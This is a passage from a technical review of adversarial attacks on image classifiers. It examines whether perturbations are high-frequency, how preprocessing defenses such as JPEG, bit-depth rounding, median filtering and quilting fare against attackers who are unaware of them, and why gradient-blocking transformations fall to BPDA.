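*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses "high" and "low" frequency relative to natural photographs, which have most of their power at low frequencies. By that standard, noise spread evenly across frequencies is high-frequency, because only about 1/16 of its power lies at frequencies up to a quarter of the maximum in each direction. A filter that keeps only those frequencies reduces the noise's L2 length to about a quarter while preserving most of a photograph's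 power. Filtering can therefore look promising even if the perturbation isn't concentrated in fine detail.

### Evidence for the high-frequency claim

Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, credited the suppression of high frequencies for the success of compression. JPEG2000 replaces JPEG's separate 8×8 blocks with a wavelet transform, so it doesn't leave visible block edges. The researchers attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet images with FGSM and the basic iterative method. They then compressed the adversarial images with both formats, in one test down to the smallest files their tools could produce. The classifier's accuracy was as follows, with ε on the 0–255 scale:

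| Compression | FGSM, ε = 5 | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | Iterative, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| Smallest JPEG | 47.5% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 22.9% |
| Smallest JPEG2000 | 63.4% | 52.3% | 42.8% | 51.1% |

Heavy compression clearly helped against these attacks, which were not designed to counter it. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because Aydemir and colleagues never measured the spectrum of a perturbation. The smallest JPEG2000 files were also about 5 KB, compared with 9 to 11.5 KB for JPEG, so JPEG2000 discarded more information of every kind. When the researchers compressed images to the same measured quality in both formats, neither format was consistently better.

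The FGSM columns also suggest that frequency is not the whole explanation. Because ε only scales FGSM's pattern of signs, the perturbations at ε = 5, 10 and 20 have the same mix of frequencies, apart from small effects of clipping. Yet accuracy after JPEG2000 compression fell from 63.4% to 42.8% as ε grew. Dziugaite and colleagues likewise found that JPEG often reversed FGSM at ε = 1 but had little effect at 5 and 10. A stronger perturbation leaves more behind at the frequencies that compression keeps, and at the others it can exceed the rounding steps and so survive.

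Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later tested this more directly in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They passed adversarial images through low-pass filters, which remove all frequencies above a cutoff, and gradually raised the cutoff. With only the lowest frequencies present, adversarial and natural images gave nearly identical accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks on adversarial images first rose to around 40%, as the filter let through more of the picture, and then fell to 0% as it let through the rest of the attack. The researchers concluded that the mid and high frequencies carry the attack on these networks. They also compared spectra by dividing the adversarial image's amplitude by the natural image's. This ratio exaggerates differences at high frequencies, where natural images have little amplitude.

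Chen and colleagues got a different result for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Accuracy on the filtered adversarial images started to fall at low and mid frequencies, so a filter that keeps those frequencies also keeps much of the attack.

Other work supports the high-frequency claim at least in part. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Low-pass filtering barely changed CLIP's internal representations of clean images or images with random noise, but abruptly changed those of adversarial images. Attacks restricted to low frequencies were inefficient. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that the damage adversarial perturbations do to an image's spectrum tends to increase with frequency. *FeatureLens* (2025), a method for detecting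 adversarial images, relies on the same tendency and uses the share of energy in low, middle and high frequency bands as features.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found more perturbation power at high frequencies than at the lowest ones in every convolutional network they tested. However, they summed the power around each ring of the frequency spectrum, and higher-frequency rings contain more points, so some of the rise would have appeared for evenly spread noise too.

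### Attacks restricted to low frequencies

Filtering a finished attack shows which frequencies that attack used. To learn whether low frequencies are safe, an attacker has to search for adversarial examples there.

Yin and colleagues added waves of a single frequency and fixed L2 norm to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate at each frequency. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, even though the waves were not optimized against it. PGD perturbations for a normally trained network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those for an adversarially trained network shifted toward low frequencies. Yin and colleagues concluded that JPEG, or any other defense that removes high frequencies, should not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

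Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, had already run such a search. They took the DCT of the whole image, allowed the attacker to change only the lowest frequencies in each direction, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack within that space:

| Share of frequencies kept in each direction | Values the attacker controls | Mean squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
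| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

With 1/64 of the original degrees of freedom, the attack still succeeded on every image. The mean squared error was 2.5 times as large, which makes the perturbation's L2 norm about 1.6 times as large. The attacker could therefore avoid high frequencies with only a small increase in distortion.

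They also tested a black-box attack, the boundary attack, which uses only the label the system returns, so the attacker does not need to know which transformation the system applies. The attack starts from a misclassified noise image and moves toward the original photograph in random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Against a system that compressed its inputs as JPEG at quality 75, or reduced them to 3 bits, the ordinary version made no progress. When they drew the random steps from low frequencies only, the mean squared error from the original fell within 30,000 queries to about 0.001, their threshold for an imperceptible change.

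Guo, Frank and Weinberger suspected that denoising transformations usually preserve low frequencies. This fits JPEG well, but it fits bit-depth reduction less well because rounding treats each pixel separately and isn't a frequency filter. The attack's success against bit-depth reduction therefore needs some further explanation.

A restricted search might work well merely because it is smaller. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* by comparing low, middle, high and randomly chosen sets of DCT frequencies, all of the same size (18.3% of the total in one setting). They used the momentum iterative method, a variant of iterative FGSM that accumulates gradients over steps, to attack the four top-placing defenses from a competition at the NeurIPS 2017 conference. Each defense put a preprocessor in front of adversarially trained classifiers.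 The preprocessors were a trained denoiser, a median filter, the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues, and a mix of shifts, zooms and rotations.

Low-frequency perturbations always did better than those from the other three sets. The researchers computed perturbations against an adversarially trained network alone, then applied them to the same network with each preprocessor in front. The low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. Against the winning defense, the denoiser, they succeeded as often as they did with no preprocessor. An attacker can therefore defeat a defense without using its details, just by choosing smoother perturbations.

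They also found that the unrestricted attack worked better against undefended networks, so networks are not generally more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. Its success rate against an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with the lowest four in each direction. At the competition's budget of 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations, though the objects in the pictures stayed recognizable. Because the L-infinity norm does not distinguish smooth patterns from fine ones, Sharma and colleagues questioned its use as a measure of visibility.

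### Why the measured spectra differ

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, traced much of the disagreement to the choice of dataset. For each frequency, they measured how strongly changing the perturbation affects the network's top class score. For normally trained networks, the effect was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The pattern held when they used a different network. It also held when they shrank the ImageNet pictures, so image size did not explain it.

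In a second experiment, dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies from the images during training lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Networks trained on larger photographs seem to depend more on low frequencies, so an attacker has more to exploit there.

Maiya and colleagues also criticized how the high-frequency belief arose. Researchers assumed that the perturbations were high-frequency because people couldn't see them, and the early success of Gaussian blur and JPEG seemed to confirm this. But we can infer little about why a filter works from its success alone, and the opposite test, removing low frequencies, is hard to run because it also removes most of what a classifier needs to recognize the object.

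*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the perturbations' spectrum to both the dataset and the network's bias toward certain frequencies. It found TinyImageNet networks much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, whereas Chen and colleagues found that mid and high frequencies accounted for the attack's effect on convolutional networks there too. The difference may come from method, since Chen and colleagues filtered finished attacks, and an attack restricted to certain frequencies can exploit weaknesses that an unrestricted one doesn't use. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, which agrees with Maiya and colleagues' findings.

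The attack method also affects the perturbation's frequency content. An L-infinity attack typically moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down. If the gradient varies smoothly across the image, this step turns it into a pattern with abrupt edges, which contain high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues noted that their low-frequency L-infinity attacks leaked into higher frequencies for this reason. This can't be the only source of high frequencies, because Shao and colleagues got similar spectra from L2 attacks. By contrast, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimizes the perturbation inside the compressed representation of a generative image model. The model's decoder turns it into smooth patterns, with power at the lowest frequencies.

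*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest recent comparison. It attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. PGD succeeded in 79% of cases when confined to low frequencies and in 82% when confined to high ones. This seems at odds with the inefficiency of low-frequency attacks on CLIP, though the two papers may well differ in model, task and budget.

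Experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that reliance on fine detail is not the main cause of adversarial examples. The researchers began with networks whose internal representations had been trained to resemble human brain activity, which makes them more robust. Across these networks and their controls, perturbations against the more robust ones had less power between 56 and 112 cycles per image. They then trained other networks to favor low frequencies directly. These networks shifted toward low frequencies much further than the brain-guided ones, but their robustness improved only modestly. Steering networks toward the middle frequencies that people use to recognize objects did not help and sometimes made them less robust.

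### A filter on four pixels

A linear model with four pixels shows how an attack can be purely high-frequency, and vanish under a filter, while the filtered model remains vulnerable. Let the model's score be

3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄,

and let the attacker raise it by changing each pixel by at most ε. The best choice follows the signs of the weights, which gives the perturbation (ε, −ε, ε, −ε). The score rises by 3ε + ε + 3ε + ε = 8ε.

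Now put a filter in front of the model that replaces pixels 1 and 2 with their average, and pixels 3 and 4 with theirs. Each pair in the perturbation averages to zero, so the same attack moves the score by 0. To attack the filtered model, substitute the averages into the score. The first pair contributes 3(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + x₂, and the second pair works the same way, so the filtered model's score is

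x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄.

Its best attack is (ε, ε, ε, ε), which passes through the filter unchanged and raises the score by 4ε.

| Perturbation | Change in score without filter | Change in score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) | 8ε | 0 |
| (ε, ε, ε, ε) | 4ε | 4ε |

The original weights are the sum of a constant part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and an alternating part, 2 · (1, −1, 1, −1). The alternating part is larger, so the strongest attack uses its whole budget there. Measuring the perturbation's spectrum would correctly show only the highest frequency that four pixels can hold. The constant part was also vulnerable, but the strongest attack on the unfiltered model does not use it.

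The filter reduced the attacker's best result from 8ε to 4ε. A test with the old attack would give 0 and greatly overstate the gain. Removing the remaining 4ε would require a filter that also discards the constant part, and then the model could not respond to the image at all. Real networks are not linear, so the factor of two does not generalize, but the same argument applies whenever a classifier uses information that the filter keeps.

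### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

Some attacks are easy to undo because they push the score only just past the decision threshold, whatever the frequency of the perturbation. Suppose the unfiltered four-pixel model labels an image "cat" when the score is above zero, and a particular image scores 2ε. To lower the score, an attacker uses the opposite signs, (−ε, ε, −ε, ε). Using the full budget lowers the score by 8ε, to −6ε. An attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change and then adds 2%, as DeepFool does, uses the same pattern at lower strength and lowers the score by only 2.04ε, to −0.04ε.

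If a processing step cancels half of each perturbation, the full-budget image's score becomes 2ε − 4ε = −2ε, and the image stays misclassified. The minimal example's score becomes 2ε − 1.02ε = 0.98ε, which restores the "cat" label. Canceling 2% of the minimal perturbation would be enough to do this, compared with 75% for the full-budget one. Random noise would also push the minimal example back across the boundary about half the time, if the noise typically moves the score by much more than 0.04ε.

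A high recovery rate against DeepFool, or against Carlini and Wagner's attack with its margin κ at 0, therefore partly reflects where the attack stopped. Chen and colleagues used κ = 0 in their version of that attack. A larger κ lets the adversarial example withstand some disturbance, and the attacker needs to know only the disturbance's approximate strength. In the four-pixel model, an attacker who expects to lose half of the perturbation must lower the score by slightly more than 4ε instead of 2ε, which is still only about half of what the budget allows.

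## Tests against attackers unaware of the transformation

Most of the early evidence for preprocessing comes from one experimental design. Researchers attack a classifier f as if it had no defense and save the adversarial images. They then apply a transformation g to each image and count how many of the transformed images f labels correctly.

If adversarial images made without knowledge of the transformation still fool the classifier after being transformed, the defense also fails against better-informed attackers, who could submit the same images. Correct classification shows only that those particular images failed. Accuracy in this test measures protection against reused attacks built for the undefended model. Such reuse can be realistic, for example if an operator takes a public classifier and privately adds compression in front of it.

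### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a measure for this design, the destruction rate. It is the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after a transformation T:

d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′)) · C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′)).

The sums run over the test images, x′ is the adversarial version of x, and C is 1 if the network gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator counts the images that the network labeled correctly before the attack but not after it. The numerator counts how many of those it labeled correctly again after the transformation.

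Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, an attack fools it on 600 of these, and blurring restores the right label for 450. The destruction rate is 450/600, or 75%. If blurring also makes the network mislabel 40 of the 200 images on which the attack failed, accuracy on the blurred adversarial images is (450 + 160)/1,000, or 61%. Some papers report the destruction rate and others report the accuracy.

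The destruction rate can be much larger than the gain in accuracy. When Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed images attacked with FGSM at ε = 16 (on the 0–255 scale), the destruction rate was 12.5%, but the network's accuracy on the adversarial images rose only from 36.3% to 36.4%. Printing and photographing the images must have caused about as many errors as it corrected.

They also tested simpler transformations on 1,000 ImageNet images, again with ε = 16, using the Inception v3 classifier and three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method and the iterative least-likely class method. The last of these steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, such as "airplane" for a photo of a dog. Changing brightness or contrast had little effect, with destruction rates below 5% for FGSM and the basic iterative method and below 20% for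 the least-likely class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG had much higher destruction rates, reaching 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks, but no transformation destroyed every adversarial example.

FGSM was the hardest of the three attacks to undo. According to *Feature Squeezing*, even JPEG compression at quality 10 destroyed at most 30% of the FGSM examples. Under the usual scaling rule, the rounding steps at quality 10 are about ten times as large as at quality 75. *Feature Squeezing* also notes that the experiment did not measure how much such heavy compression reduces accuracy on clean images.

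### JPEG against small and large perturbations

Dziugaite and colleagues fixed JPEG quality at 75 and varied the size of the perturbation. They ran FGSM against OverFeat, an older ImageNet classifier, on every image in the validation set. Accuracy on the original images was 58%.

| ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
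| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The last column divides the accuracy gained from JPEG by the accuracy lost to the attack. In one example at ε = 1, the network gave a photograph the label "agama", a kind of lizard, with probability 0.99. The attack reduced that probability to 0.00006 and made "rock crab" the top label, and compression restored "agama" to 0.96. At ε = 10, compression recovered only about a sixth of the lost accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues noted that even their largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye, and concluded that JPEG was far from a solution.

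Stronger compression removes more of a large perturbation, but it also removes more of the picture. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found the same limit in a different task, distinguishing computer-generated pictures from real ones. It attacked three detectors, then compressed or blurred the attacked pictures as a website might. JPEG at quality 90 improved the detectors' performance slightly because it weakened the perturbations. Stronger compression or blur made performance worse again, since the detectors also lost accuracy on unattacked pictures. Attacked fakes generally still passed as real after compression or blurring.

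### Rounding and smoothing in *Feature Squeezing*

*Feature Squeezing* reports the most systematic of the early tests, with eleven attacks on three datasets. For each dataset, the researchers used the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly, because some attacks were too slow to run on more. They tuned the attacks to produce confident mistakes. Carlini and Wagner's attacks aim at a chosen wrong class, so the researchers ran each one twice, once toward the class listed after the true one and once toward the least likely class. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with a range where the two targets gave different results.

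| Filter | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | CW-L2 | CW-L∞ | CW-L0 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 11% | 3–10% | 0% | 0% | 69.70% |
| 5 bits | 2% | 0% | 21% | 66–68% | 33–60% | 7–18% | 69.40% |
| 4 bits | 5% | 4% | 44% | 82–84% | 66–79% | 38–67% | 68.00% |
| Median, 2×2 | 22% | 28% | 72% | 81–84% | 75–81% | 85% | 65.40% |
| Median, 3×3 | 33% | 41% | 66% | 77–79% | 73–76% | 79–81% | 62.10% |
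| Non-local means | 10% | 25% | 57% | 86–87% | 77–82% | 43–47% | 65.40% |

The best filter depends on the attack. Non-local means did best against CW-L2, the 2×2 median against CW-L0, and the 3×3 median against FGSM, though it still left two thirds of the images misclassified. The clean-image column can't be compared directly with the others, because it includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. An accuracy of 84% on images that the network originally got right corresponds to about 59% of all images. That is reasonably close to the 2×2 median filter's 65.4% on clean images, so the filter undid most of the CW-L2 attack. It lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

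On MNIST, rounding to 1 bit raised accuracy on CW-L∞ images from 0% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%. The largest change the attack made to any pixel in an image averaged about 0.25 to 0.28, which is too small to make a nearly black or nearly white pixel round to the opposite value. Against CW-L0, 1-bit rounding left accuracy at 0%, while a 3×3 median filter raised it to between 59% and 67%. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter raised average accuracy over all eleven attacks from 2% to 77% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%.

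*Feature Squeezing* also compared 1-bit rounding with adversarial training on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Under PGD with ε = 0.4, the rounded network kept 87.60% accuracy, while a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 fell to 14.84%. Combining the two gave 94.21%. A perturbation of 0.4 cannot push a pure black or white pixel past the 0.5 cutoff, which explains much of the rounding's success. The comparison also favored rounding because the paper's threat model gives the attacker the network's weights but no knowledge of the filter, so the attack could take adversarial training into account but not rounding.

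The paper recommends its filters mainly for detecting attacks. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean images, the best combinations of filters caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, they caught only 43% of the successful examples made with FGSM.

Xu and colleagues tested the 2×2 median filter against Carlini and Wagner's attacks on a larger sample of 1,000 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the filter cut the success rate of the targeted L2 attack from 100% to 3.3%, but accuracy rose only to 67.2%. The other 29.5% of the images received a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target. Most of those are probably ordinary errors, since the network with the filter classified only 73.0% of clean images correctly. Still, a defense can look much better when a paper reports only how often the attack reaches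 its target.

### Why a one-step attack outlasts a refined one

FGSM is the crudest of these attacks and usually the weakest against an undefended network, but it repeatedly survived transformations that almost completely undid CW-L2 and DeepFool. The clearest side-by-side numbers come from Zhang and Gao's *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), which tested JPEG compression at quality 75 on ResNet-v2-50, an ImageNet network. Compression lowered clean accuracy from 65.4% to 60.5%.

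| Attack | No defense | JPEG, quality 75 | Total-variance minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 17.5% | 41.1% | 44.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 14.4% | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 13.2% | 21.1% | 22.7% |
| Iterative FGSM, ε = 2 | 15.1% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 | 9.5% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| DeepFool | 9.7% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| CW-L2 | 9.3% | 60.3% | 58.8% |

The classifier was almost as accurate on compressed DeepFool and CW-L2 images as on compressed clean images, but JPEG recovered only 8 points of accuracy against FGSM at ε = 8.

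Simple filtering works better against DeepFool and CW-L2 than against FGSM partly because their perturbations are smaller. FGSM always uses its whole perturbation budget, while DeepFool and CW-L2 look for the smallest change that works. In the ImageNet tests of *Feature Squeezing*, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 3.0 for FGSM, 0.7 for DeepFool, and 0.7 to 1.0 for CW-L2. Xu and colleagues also attribute part of filtering's success against such attacks to how little they change the image.

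Perturbation size can't explain why JPEG did more against iterative FGSM than against FGSM at the same ε. Kurakin and colleagues proposed that iterative attacks exploit subtler patterns, and Xie and colleagues gave much the same reason for expecting random resizing and padding to work. FGSM takes one large step, so it can only use a direction that works over a long distance, while an iterative attack can adjust to the network's response at each point it reaches.

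The photographs of printed images fit this account. For each attack and ε, Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate on 102 randomly chosen images and on 102 images selected because the network had classified the clean version correctly and the adversarial version wrongly with at least 80% confidence. In the rates below, an image counts as correctly classified only if the network's top choice is the true label.

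| Attack | ε | Random images | Images with confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least-likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The samples are small, particularly for the random images, where only images that fooled the classifier count, but the direction of the difference is consistent. Selecting confident mistakes lowered the destruction rate for FGSM at all four values of ε tested and raised it for both iterative attacks at all four. Kurakin and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through adaptations too fine to survive being photographed.

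If the attack's weakness is its fine adaptation to one network, replacing the network should weaken it about as much as compressing the image. Zhang and Gao ran this comparison too, though for another purpose, by making adversarial images on a larger network, ResNet-v2-101, and testing them on ResNet-v2-50 with no transformation. At ε = 4, accuracy was 54.7% for iterative FGSM and 34.6% for FGSM, compared with 50.0% and 29.4% when the images were made on ResNet-v2-50 itself and then compressed. Changing the network therefore weakened the attacks slightly more than JPEG did, and in both cases accuracy was higher against iterative FGSM. Applying JPEG to the images from the larger network added only 1.5 points of accuracy for iterative FGSM and 5.5 for FGSM. Against the translation-invariant version of FGSM, which is designed to transfer between networks, JPEG lowered accuracy from 48.4% to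 47.0%. Much of JPEG's apparent benefit in an unaware test therefore comes from the attack's poor transfer to any system other than the one it was made for.

Iterative attacks sometimes survive preprocessing. In the ImageNet results of *Feature Squeezing*, iterative FGSM had half the budget of FGSM, yet a 2×2 median filter restored only 28% of its images and 4-bit rounding only 4%. The researchers had tuned the attack for high confidence, and the network's average confidence in the wrong label was 99.7%. Zhang and Gao used a different network, settings and transformation, so we can't tell which of these explains the disagreement.

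Against the targeted CW-L2 attack on MNIST, the same 2×2 median filter gave 87.9% accuracy in the tests by Xu and colleagues and 51% in *Feature Squeezing*. Both tests targeted the class after the true one, and both apparently used networks based on Carlini's published code. The sample sizes differed, but the gap is most likely due to the attack's settings. The first test kept the defaults, apart from a lower limit on the number of iterations, while the second was set to produce high-confidence examples. An attacker who simply wanted a safer margin of misclassification would have substantially reduced the filter's benefit without knowing about it.

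This seems to contradict the results with photographs, where more confident iterative adversarial examples were easier to destroy. The attacks probably gain confidence in different ways. With ε fixed, an iterative attack can only become more confident by fitting the network more closely. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so it can use a larger perturbation instead.

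### Retraining the network on transformed images

Guo and colleagues extended the test against unaware attackers by retraining networks on transformed images, so that the classifier was trained on the defense's distortion, and by varying which network the attacker could use. All their attackers ignored the transformation.

| Setup | Network the attacker uses | Network behind the transformation |
|---|---|---|
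| Transformation at test time only | Ordinary ResNet-50 | The same ordinary ResNet-50 |
| Retrained network, old attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Networks retrained on transformed images |
| Retrained network, new attack | The retrained network, without the transformation | The same retrained network |

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* tests FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and CW-L2 on ImageNet and measures attack strength as the L2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image. To reach a given strength with CW-L2, it multiplies the minimal perturbation by a constant. Many of its comparisons use a strength of 0.06, which for a picture of average brightness is an L2 length of about 12, more than ten times that of the CW-L2 examples in *Feature Squeezing*. The results are therefore not due only to attacks that stop just past the decision boundary.

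When images were transformed only at test time, averaging the predictions over 30 random crops worked best. It correctly classified 40% to 60% of the adversarial images, compared with at most 76% of clean ones. Total-variance minimization and image quilting were correct on 30% to 40%. Quilting's accuracy hardly fell as the attack grew stronger, but it was already much lower on clean images. Guo and colleagues suspected that cropping had an unfair advantage because the network was trained on randomly cropped images but not on quilted or smoothed ones.

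The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 for each transformation and tested it on the same adversarial images as before, which had been made for the ordinary network. Accuracy rose for every transformation, and they reported that quilting defended against 80% to 90% of the attacks even at a strength near 0.08. They also tried four network architectures and combined the defenses by averaging predictions. Their best system, an Inception-v4 network with cropping, total-variance minimization and quilting, had an accuracy of 75.1% on clean images and about 71% against all four attacks.

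These attacks were made for one network and tested on another with different weights and, in most cases, a different architecture, so the results reflect the change of network as well as the transformation. To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the retrained network but still left the transformation out of the attack. Accuracy fell sharply, as shown below for the quilting ResNet-50 at an attack strength of 0.06.

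| Attack | Old attack, on the ordinary network | New attack, on the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 65.45% | 39.55% |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.59% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 34.54% |
| CW-L2 | 64.11% | 30.51% |

An attacker with the right weights cut the accuracy of the quilting defense roughly in half without trying to account for the quilting. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did worse than the other transformations in this setup, and Guo and colleagues called them weak defenses. They described cropping, total-variance minimization and quilting as "fairly robust defenses in the white-box setting", although the attacker did not have the transformation and they labeled the experiment gray-box in its heading.

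Their best-known comparison is with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against several other networks. The attacks again have a strength of 0.06, and each row gives the accuracy of one defense.

| Defense | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | CW-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total-variance minimization | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
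| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

Ensemble adversarial training did better than the transformations on clean images and against FGSM, which it uses in training, but worse against the other three attacks. Against DeepFool, the combination of cropping, total-variance minimization and quilting reached 51.51% accuracy, compared with 1.84% for ensemble adversarial training.

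That contrast is weaker evidence about the two methods than it seems, because the attackers knew different amounts about the defenses. An adversarially trained network has no separate component for the attacker to overlook, so its 1.84% accuracy was measured against an attack on the complete defense. The 51.51% was measured against an attacker who knew the network but not the transformations applied to its input. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this difference favored their method. They also noted that ensemble adversarial training had the advantage of prior knowledge of one of the attacks. The two methods also used different architectures. The comparison supports only the narrow conclusion that a hidden transformation can hinder an attacker more than this kind of adversarial training hinders one who knows everything about it.

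### The case for randomness and missing gradients

Guo and colleagues argued that what matters most in practice is whether an attacker who knows about the transformation can incorporate it into the attack. They considered the median filter weak by this standard, because an attacker can compute gradients through it and run any of the usual attacks on the combined system. The same filter gives some of the highest accuracies in the ImageNet results of *Feature Squeezing*, where the attacker does not know about it.

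They gave two reasons why total-variance minimization and quilting should hold up better. The first is that an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through either. The attacker might replace quilting's discrete choice of patches with a smooth approximation, but they expected the graph cut that joins the patches to complicate this.

The other reason is randomness. If the defense makes new random draws for every image, the attacker cannot aim at one known output of g and has to fool the classifier for the whole distribution of outputs, which Guo and colleagues considered harder than fooling it for a single image. They saw differentiability as a disadvantage of adversarially trained networks, because the standard attacks apply to them directly. This property helps evaluators, because it makes a low accuracy like 1.84% easy to discover.

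"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" says its gray-box results "suggest that randomness is particularly crucial". Cropping, total-variance minimization and quilting, which all involved random draws in those tests, did better than bit-depth reduction and JPEG, which are deterministic. But the attack ran on the network alone, so the attacker never had to account for the randomness. A quilting defense that made its random choices once and reused them would have faced exactly the same adversarial images. A simpler explanation is that the three successful transformations alter the picture much more than 3-bit rounding or mild JPEG does, so the image the network receives differs more from the one the attack was computed on.

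The argument about informed attackers was thus a prediction, and Guo and colleagues left attacks designed to get around their defenses to future work. Zhang and Gao include a small test of such an attack alongside their tests of unaware attackers. It uses BPDA, which runs the real transformation on the image but substitutes a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. On an Inception-v4 network, BPDA reduced accuracy from 74% to 1% with JPEG and from 74% to 0% with total-variance minimization. Under the unaware DeepFool attack on ResNet-v2-50, accuracy with the same two transformations had been 60.0% and 57.6%.

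## Attacks through non-differentiable transformations

BPDA can defeat JPEG compression because the rounding step blocks the gradients used to find adversarial examples but does not remove the examples themselves. Bit-depth reduction is little more than rounding, so it has the same weakness.

### Why rounding stops a gradient search

Rounding to 3 bits turns pixel values of 0.37 and 0.371 both into 3/7, because the output changes only when a pixel crosses a threshold such as 0.357. The derivative is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. *FaceGuard* (2021), a paper on detecting manipulated faces, describes the same problem in JPEG, where the gradient through quantization is zero except at exact half-integers.

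By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x),

where J_g is the matrix of the transformation's derivatives. For rounding, J_g contains only zeros, so the product is zero however steeply the loss changes with z. FGSM then adds ε · sign(0) = 0 to every pixel, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

A zero gradient only shows that very small changes have no effect, and the attacker can make larger ones. Suppose a model computes the score 2z₁ − z₂ from two pixels after 3-bit rounding, and gives the correct label when the score is above 0.3. The pixels (0.37, 0.40) both round to 3/7, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. No change smaller than 0.012 affects it. But with a budget of 0.031, the attacker can lower the first pixel to 0.339, which rounds to 2/7. The score drops to 1/7, or 0.14, and the label becomes wrong. The exact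 gradient is zero and doesn't reveal this drop, but an attacker who tried random points within the budget would find it about 29% of the time.

### Attacks before BPDA

A median filter has a usable gradient, so an attacker can optimize through it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the filter inside the model and ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on the whole system. TensorFlow, the software they used, had no median filter, so they wrote one.

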